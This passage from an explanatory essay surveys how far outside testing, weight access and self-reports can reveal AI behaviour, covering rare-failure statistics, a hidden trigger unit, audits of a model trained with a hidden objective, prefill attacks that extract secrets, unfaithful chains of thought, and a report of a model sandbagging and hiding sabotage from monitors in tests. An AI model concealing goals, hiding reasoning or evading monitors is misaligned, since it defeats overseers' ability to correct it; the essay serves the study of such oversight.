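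New inputs reveal little here, since the picture already covers every pixel, but changing the weights reveals much more. Small changes to a Picbreeder network tend to produce meaningful variations on the picture, whereas small changes to a copy tend to make it incoherent. This difference may also affect further training. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) concludes that well-organised networks like Picbreeder's are less prone to losing what they have learned when trained on something new. All of this evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures, and language models may behave differently.

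The alarm shows why retraining can make networks that behave alike start to behave differently. Suppose an engineer wants the output at (5, 2) to be 4 instead of 3. The engineer uses gradient descent on that one example and adjusts only the weights from the hidden units to the output. In Network 1, the weight on h1 rises from 1 to 1.33, and the weight on h2 stays the same because h2 is zero at these readings. In Network 2, all three units are active, so the weights change from 2, −1 and 1 to about 2.08, −0.87 and 1.05. Both networks now output 4 at (5, 2).

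Before the retraining, both networks sounded the alarm only when the readings differed by more than 1, for all readings from 0 to 10. Now, when both sensors read 10, Network 1 still outputs 0, but Network 2 outputs about 1.8, so its alarm sounds even though the readings are equal. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier outputs alone.

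## What testing from outside can miss

The reconstruction theorems assume that someone knows a network's output for every input. In practice, testers try a sample of inputs and have to guess the outputs for the rest. How much they can learn from a sample that shows no failures depends on how rare the failure is and on whether the model will receive the same kinds of input in use.

### The rule of three

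Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, and a tester runs n independent tests on inputs like those in use. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them do is

(1 − p)^n

If no test fails, the tester can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, so we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

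p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n clean tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 100 tests the rule gives 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%. (The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one series of tests in twenty would be so clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower, which would also depend on what we believed before testing.)

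A million clean tests are therefore consistent with up to three failures per million uses, or about 3,000 in a billion. The true number may be zero, but nobody could tell from those tests. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. A thousand clean tests are consistent with up to three million failures in a billion uses.

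All of this assumes that use resembles the tests. Network 2 gives the right answer for all readings from 0 to 10, so it would pass a million tests in that range. But the alarm stays silent at (−3, 0), where the readings differ by 3. If a faulty sensor produced those readings in 1% of uses, the alarm would fail ten million times in a billion uses, not 3,000 times. The tests also have to be independent. A million prompts written from a thousand templates may give little more information than a thousand tests, if prompts from the same template tend to fail together. And some models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

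Even rewording a question can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models under test. For one question, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would answer harmfully less than once in a million tries. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, they estimated that it would do so 19% of the time.

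### One input in 2^100

Some failures are too rare for any amount of sampling. Suppose a network takes 100 bits, each 0 or 1, and has this hidden unit:

t = ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x100 − 99)

If every bit is 1, the sum is 100 and t is 1. Otherwise, t is 0. The rest of the network can use t to change its output on that one input without changing its output on any other input.

A 100-bit input has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30. If a behaviour appears on one input in 2^n, then m random tests find it with a probability of at most m/2^n. If only one 100-bit input triggers the behaviour, a computer that ran a billion tests a second and never repeated one would need about 20 trillion years for an even chance of finding it. That is more than a thousand times the age of the universe, and each extra bit of input doubles the time needed. Even 100 bits is a short input, since a computer typically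 uses 104 bits to store the words "open the door".

Missing the trigger in random tests matters when somebody knows the trigger and enters it on purpose, or when ordinary use contains something the tests left out, such as next year's date. It wouldn't matter if the inputs in use were also random, because the chance that a billion uses would include the trigger is less than one in 10^21.

Someone who could read this network's weights would notice t at once, because all its incoming weights are 1 and its bias is −99. For a small ReLU network, a solver could also prove that a whole region of inputs contains no trigger. In a large network, the weights that produce a rare behaviour may be much harder to recognise.

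### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Outside testers can miss harmful replies if they ask each question only once. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe reply today might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

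So each question has a probability of producing the behaviour, even if the tester has never seen it happen. Jones and colleagues call this the *elicitation probability*, and use it to predict how bad the worst question will be in a much larger set. They turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, but it spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, says that the tails of many distributions take one of three forms. In one of these, the Gumbel form, the share S of questions that score above ψ satisfies

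ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for high enough scores, where a and b are constants. This is a straight line, so a tester can fit it to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation and extend it to sets that are too large to test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of questions divides ln p by the same factor, here 2. The worst of 10,000 questions should have a probability of about 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1. A tester who had seen no harmful replies to the first 1,000 questions could predict that the worst of the next 100,000 would get a harmful reply about one time in ten.

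To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, they evaluated 100 to 1,000 questions and forecast the probability for the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. However, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been very far off.

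Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes only one run of the model to calculate. This probability is only a proxy for harm, since the same instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword specific to each substance. In three cases out of four, the method correctly predicted whether any question's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

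The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, because checking a forecast for a billion questions would mean running them. They also drew the evaluation and the larger set from the same source, so the method doesn't account for users who ask new kinds of question. It also requires the evaluation to contain some sign of the behaviour. If a behaviour appears only when a trigger is present (t = 1), an evaluation that misses the trigger yields only probabilities of zero. Every score is then minus infinity, so the tester cannot fit a line to extrapolate from.

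Testers who have the weights can measure small probabilities faster. Angell and colleagues do this with *importance sampling*. They add a vector to the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample from this altered model, and correct for the alteration. If half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely there as in the original, then the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The result is a statement about inputs and outputs, "The model answers this question harmfully once in 10,000 tries", but they needed white-box access to get it. The method also relies on another language model to judge which replies are harmful, and that model can be wrong.

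### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to avoid sampling the model altogether. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can multiply the three chances to get 10^−18. Estimating the separate chances takes about three million samples, while seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

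The alarm provides another example. Suppose both sensors measure the same temperature, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. How often will Network 1's output exceed 8? The difference between the readings is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. An output above 8 therefore requires a difference of more than 5.66 standard deviations, which happens about 15 times in a billion. A tester would need about 65 million samples to expect to see it once. (The law y = |x1 − x2| would serve just as well here, but most networks don't have such a short law.)

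This is harder in a deep network, because each ReLU cuts off part of the distribution, and what comes out is no longer normal. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, deal with this by carrying corrections forward from layer to layer. They track the average of each unit, then how pairs of units vary together, then groups of three, and so on. These quantities are called *cumulants*, and tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but slower to compute. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network like the alarm's.)

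Wu and colleagues studied networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Estimating the average output to within an error of about ε by sampling takes roughly 1/ε² runs. In a network with n units per layer, each run takes about n² multiplications, for a total of about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes only about n/ε² multiplications if the number of layers stays fixed and ε is small enough. The proof assumes that the units apply polynomials instead of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU.

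In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Sampling can miss rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced a network's last ReLU with a threshold that the network seldom crossed, and estimated how often it would cross it. With the same amount of computation as their method, a sampler could run the network 5,695 times. If the true rate is far below one in 5,695, the sampler will usually find no crossings, and a single crossing will lead to a huge overestimate. Their method had an error of under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times lower than that.

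There are several reasons not to expect this for a chatbot soon. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC says its programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware. More seriously, the method relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular combinations of many units important, and the method leaves these combinations out. ARC thinks an estimator for a trained network would need information, built up during training, about which combinations to track. It has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

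*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, lists further obstacles. ARC has no general way of describing the structure that training puts into a network, and it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example. The researcher writes that continued failure to find good examples "will be a huge red flag". Cryptography presents another obstacle, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, white-box access would be no better than black-box access. ARC hopes to get around this by watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

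Real inputs are also a problem, because no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC accepts that it will have to learn about those inputs from samples. It is more willing to trust these samples because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to people.

ARC and the competition site AIcrowd are running an open contest to predict the average activations of random networks from their weights. Phase 2 uses 16-layer networks and closes on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd says ARC's published methods break down as networks get deeper.

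As with the diamond, ARC intends its explanations for a computer to apply, not for people to read. If the programme succeeds, people will get a statement about inputs and outputs, such as how often the model will cause a catastrophe.

### Auditors with different access

Auditors don't have ARC's estimator, so they must choose among existing tools. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, look for the mechanism behind those failures, and retrain the model to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. An auditor with black-box access can't do any of these directly. This is a good argument that white-box auditors have more options, since they can also run every black-box test. But Casper and colleagues based their case on a review of methods and did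 not compare auditors who had different access to the same model.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a language model that Anthropic trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores from the *reward models* that rate replies during training, even where those scores were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

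The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence that access to the weights made the difference. The three successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the reward models' mistakes, and searching it was one of their methods. The fourth team might have succeeded with the data alone. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team with the least access had a one in four chance of being the one that failed.

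Later comparisons were less favourable to white-box methods. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. One white-box method, the *logit lens*, turns the activations of a middle layer into a prediction of the next word. When the secret word was "smile", its probability rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word.

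*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compared more methods on the same kind of problem. Auditors consistently did better with information from inside the model than with only ordinary prompts and replies. But when the prompts asked for the secret directly, black-box attacks worked better. In one such attack, the tester writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and lets the model continue.

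The paper's explanation is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret word internally, so there may be nothing in its activations to find, but it has to use the word internally to give a hint about it. A white-box auditor therefore still has to choose good inputs.

The winning attack is "black-box" in the sense that it doesn't require anyone to read or change the weights. But it requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't let users do, so an outside auditor would need the developer's permission.

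*AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on a collection of models with hidden behaviours that they are trained not to admit. An AI agent investigated the models and did best with black-box tools. This result is useful for anyone planning to automate audits, but it depends partly on how well the agent could use each tool. A white-box tool might have done poorly because it found nothing, or because the agent couldn't make sense of what it found.

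In all these studies, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. That let them check the auditors' answers, which nobody can do with a behaviour that arose by accident. But planting a secret can make it artificially easy to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* reports that some training left activation patterns biased towards the secret, which made white-box methods look better than they would be in practice.

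The planted behaviours also leave evidence in ordinary conversation. A model that hints at its secret word gives an outside auditor a clue in every reply. If it hinted on only one input in 2^100, the auditor would almost certainly never see a hint.

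## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning fills the gap

An auditor who can't see inside a language model can still ask it how it reached an answer. Suppose it replies that it added two numbers by carrying the 1. That reply is another output, and the internal explanation it gives may be false.

### Reasoning before an answer and explaining it afterwards

A chain of thought can help cause a language model's answer, because each step the model writes becomes part of its input. For example, a model might work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by writing 21, then 42, and then the answer, 49. An explanation that the model writes after the answer can't have caused that answer.

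The network outputs each word of a chain of thought and then takes it as input, so the chain is an intermediate step in the chatbot's processing that people can read without having the weights. But the text can help cause an answer and still leave out other causes, or affect the answer less than it seems to. Researchers test its effect by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early study of this kind on Claude models, in which the effect varied greatly from task to task.

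### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to answer 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

They found a different method inside the model. One group of features estimates the sum at about 92. Another group handles only the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92.

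To find this, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network that approximates its activations using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They then traced which features increased the activation of which others as the model worked towards its answer. To work out what a feature responds to, they ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted the feature's activation for each sum on a grid. A feature for sums ending in 5, for example, would appear as diagonal stripes.

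This tracing describes the substitute model, so the researchers also changed activations in the original model. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in other texts too, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers swapped the feature for the "9 plus 9" one, the prediction changed to 1998.

The school method is a false account of the model's steps, but it predicts the right answers because both methods give the correct sum. They are functionally equivalent, like the alarm networks, so correct answers can't show which one the model used, but mistakes might. For example, 32 + 41 is 73. If the model's rough estimate were 79, the nearest number ending in 3 would be 83. Nobody using the school method could get 83 by forgetting to carry, because this sum involves no carrying.

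Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas training shaped its circuits for addition directly. They also warn that their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small part of the mechanism.

The researchers used the same tools to study the reasoning a model writes before its answer. When the model wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, it really did compute the square root of 64. It can't directly compute cos(23423), and in one case it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another case, the last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and a user suggested that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers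 changed the user's suggestion, the model's working changed to match, whereas in the square-root problem it always arrived at 8.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Changing a user's suggestion doesn't require access to the weights, so researchers can run this kind of test on many models. The best-known version comes from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If it switches to that option, the researchers check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Young reports that in their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

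Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. The table shows how often their reasoning acknowledged the hint in those runs, as judged by two methods.

| Model | Judged by keywords, then by three models | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
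| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

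A model's score depends heavily on the method of judging. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while the keyword method accepted any matching phrase. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. Even by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment, DeepSeek-R1's score is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that this is because the newer hints are more explicit, the judge is more generous, and the model may have been updated. These percentages are therefore not fixed properties of the models.

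How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

A model that switches to the hinted option without mentioning the hint may not have been influenced by it, since a model that is unsure of its answer might switch by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even when it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint makes the model more likely to write "Option C fits the symptoms better", and that sentence then leads it to choose C. The text shows how the model got from the sentence to the answer, but not why it wrote the sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025)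 proposes locating such effects by having the model rewrite its reasoning many times from different points and comparing the answers.

Users often see only the final answer, which is even less informative than the reasoning text. Using keywords alone, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55.4% of cases only the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. Young describes this as suppression, but models may simply have learned to answer multiple-choice questions as people usually do, by giving reasons for the answer without describing how they came to it.

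### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Someone who only wants to catch misbehaviour doesn't need a complete account of a model's reasoning. If a model that plans to cheat usually writes down the plan, a monitor that reads its chain of thought can catch most of the cheating. Researchers call this property *monitorability*.

Training can make a model's account of its reasoning less reliable. Young reports that when reinforcement learning by Chen and colleagues led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

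OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and could sometimes hide sabotage that the testers had asked it to carry out.

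OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

A model's design can also affect how much of its reasoning appears in words. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass activations through the same layers several times before writing a word. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody can read the steps of a model's reasoning.

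### Noticing an implanted thought

People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain what philosophers call *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. If language models have something similar, an auditor could learn things from their reports that nobody could work out from their behaviour.

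The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In another, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar failure with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models could guess their own temperature no better than another model's.

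In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested introspection by changing a model's internal state. He recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison text to get a pattern representing capitals. He then told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might implant a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model replied that it noticed an implanted thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

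With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the implanted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing implanted, Anthropic's publicly available models never claimed to have noticed anything. The model also reported the thought before it had written anything that might have given the concept away. Lindsey still calls the ability highly unreliable and says other details in the replies may be invented.

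Later studies confirmed that models can detect the change, but cast doubt on how well they can identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't reliably identify what it is. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false alarms in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

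### Training a model to explain itself

Models may be able to learn to explain themselves accurately, even if they don't do so by default. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model, then trained it to explain itself, using the experimental results as the correct answers.

In one experiment, researchers copied activations from one run of a model into another. The model normally completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If researchers copy in some activations from "Rome is the capital of", the answer may stay the same or change to "Italy", depending on which activations they copy. The model learned to predict the result without anyone copying the activations. In a second task, it learned to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect its answer.

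The table shows how often each model's prediction about Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was exactly right.

| What the model predicts | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of swapping activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training made far more difference than self-knowledge did, since a different model, Llama, learned to do much of the same job. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's remaining advantage to privileged access. This may mean only that a model finds it easier to read activations that resemble its own. In a third task, describing what features respond to, the older Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. (The trained explainer is also a changed copy of the model it describes, so strictly speaking it isn't explaining itself.)

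Models trained to report on an internal signal can learn to give correct reports without using that signal, and accuracy scores don't show this. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that this happened under ordinary training. Changing the signal during training, so that only a model that used it could answer correctly, reduced the problem.

A self-explanation can also be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that self-explanations do help, based mainly on decisions about tables of data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested more open-ended prompts and found that a model's ordinary explanations did not help five other models predict how it would respond when the prompts were altered. After the model was trained to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker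 predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Which internal states a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues asked which of its internal representations a model can report. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that token immediately or later. They use the term *J-space* for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for.

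Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the model's internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". They then used a different method to measure the model's representations of many concepts, and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so 5% of the time.

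The model also uses information that isn't in the J-space. When it continues a passage with lines of a fixed length, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, so it must be keeping track of the length. But no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65.

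A model can therefore give the correct line length when asked, even though its decision about where to break the line didn't go through the representation it reports from. Something like this may have happened with 36 + 59, if the features for rough sums and last digits lie outside the J-space. Other arithmetic does appear in the J-space. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any working, 21, 42 and 49 came to the top at successively later layers.

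The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and swapping number words often didn't change the model's answers. A number that seems to be missing from the J-space might be there in a form the method can't detect.

### When a self-report counts as evidence

A tester with black-box access can check what a self-report implies about inputs and outputs. If the self-report is that a professor's opinion in the prompt had no effect on the answer, the tester can delete the opinion and see whether the answer changes. A claim that passes many such tests is a well-supported input-output explanation, even though it came from the model. A claim about the steps in between, such as carrying the 1 in an addition, needs more evidence than these tests provide.

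Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report on its own state. The report must be accurate, unlike the claim about carrying the 1. It must also depend on the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it learned to say so in training. The state must also inform the report internally, without the model having to read its own output. A model that has just mentioned bread six times can infer from that text that it is preoccupied with bread. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. If researchers stimulate a model's representation of the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation made "love" the most likely next word.

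Researchers can test the first three conditions by changing the internal state, leaving the visible text the same, and checking that the report changes to match. The fourth is much harder to test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could detect implanted thoughts with a simple rule, reporting an alteration whenever its activations were unusually large, without monitoring anything as a state of its own. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further than most by identifying internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change. An auditor may not need the fourth condition, just as drivers can rely on a fuel gauge that has no awareness of what it measures.

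So far, confirming a model's report about its internal steps has required white-box access, because someone has to find or change those steps to compare them with the report. Li and colleagues are optimistic about self-explanation, but say that people must still check it against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

An auditor without the weights could rely on somebody else's tests of whether the model reports accurately on itself. But further training can change those reports as well as the model's behaviour. The model with a hidden objective that four teams audited did not disclose the objective when asked, because its developers had penalised it during training for doing so. The auditor would need to know that the tests covered the current version of the model, and that nobody had since trained it to give different answers about itself.
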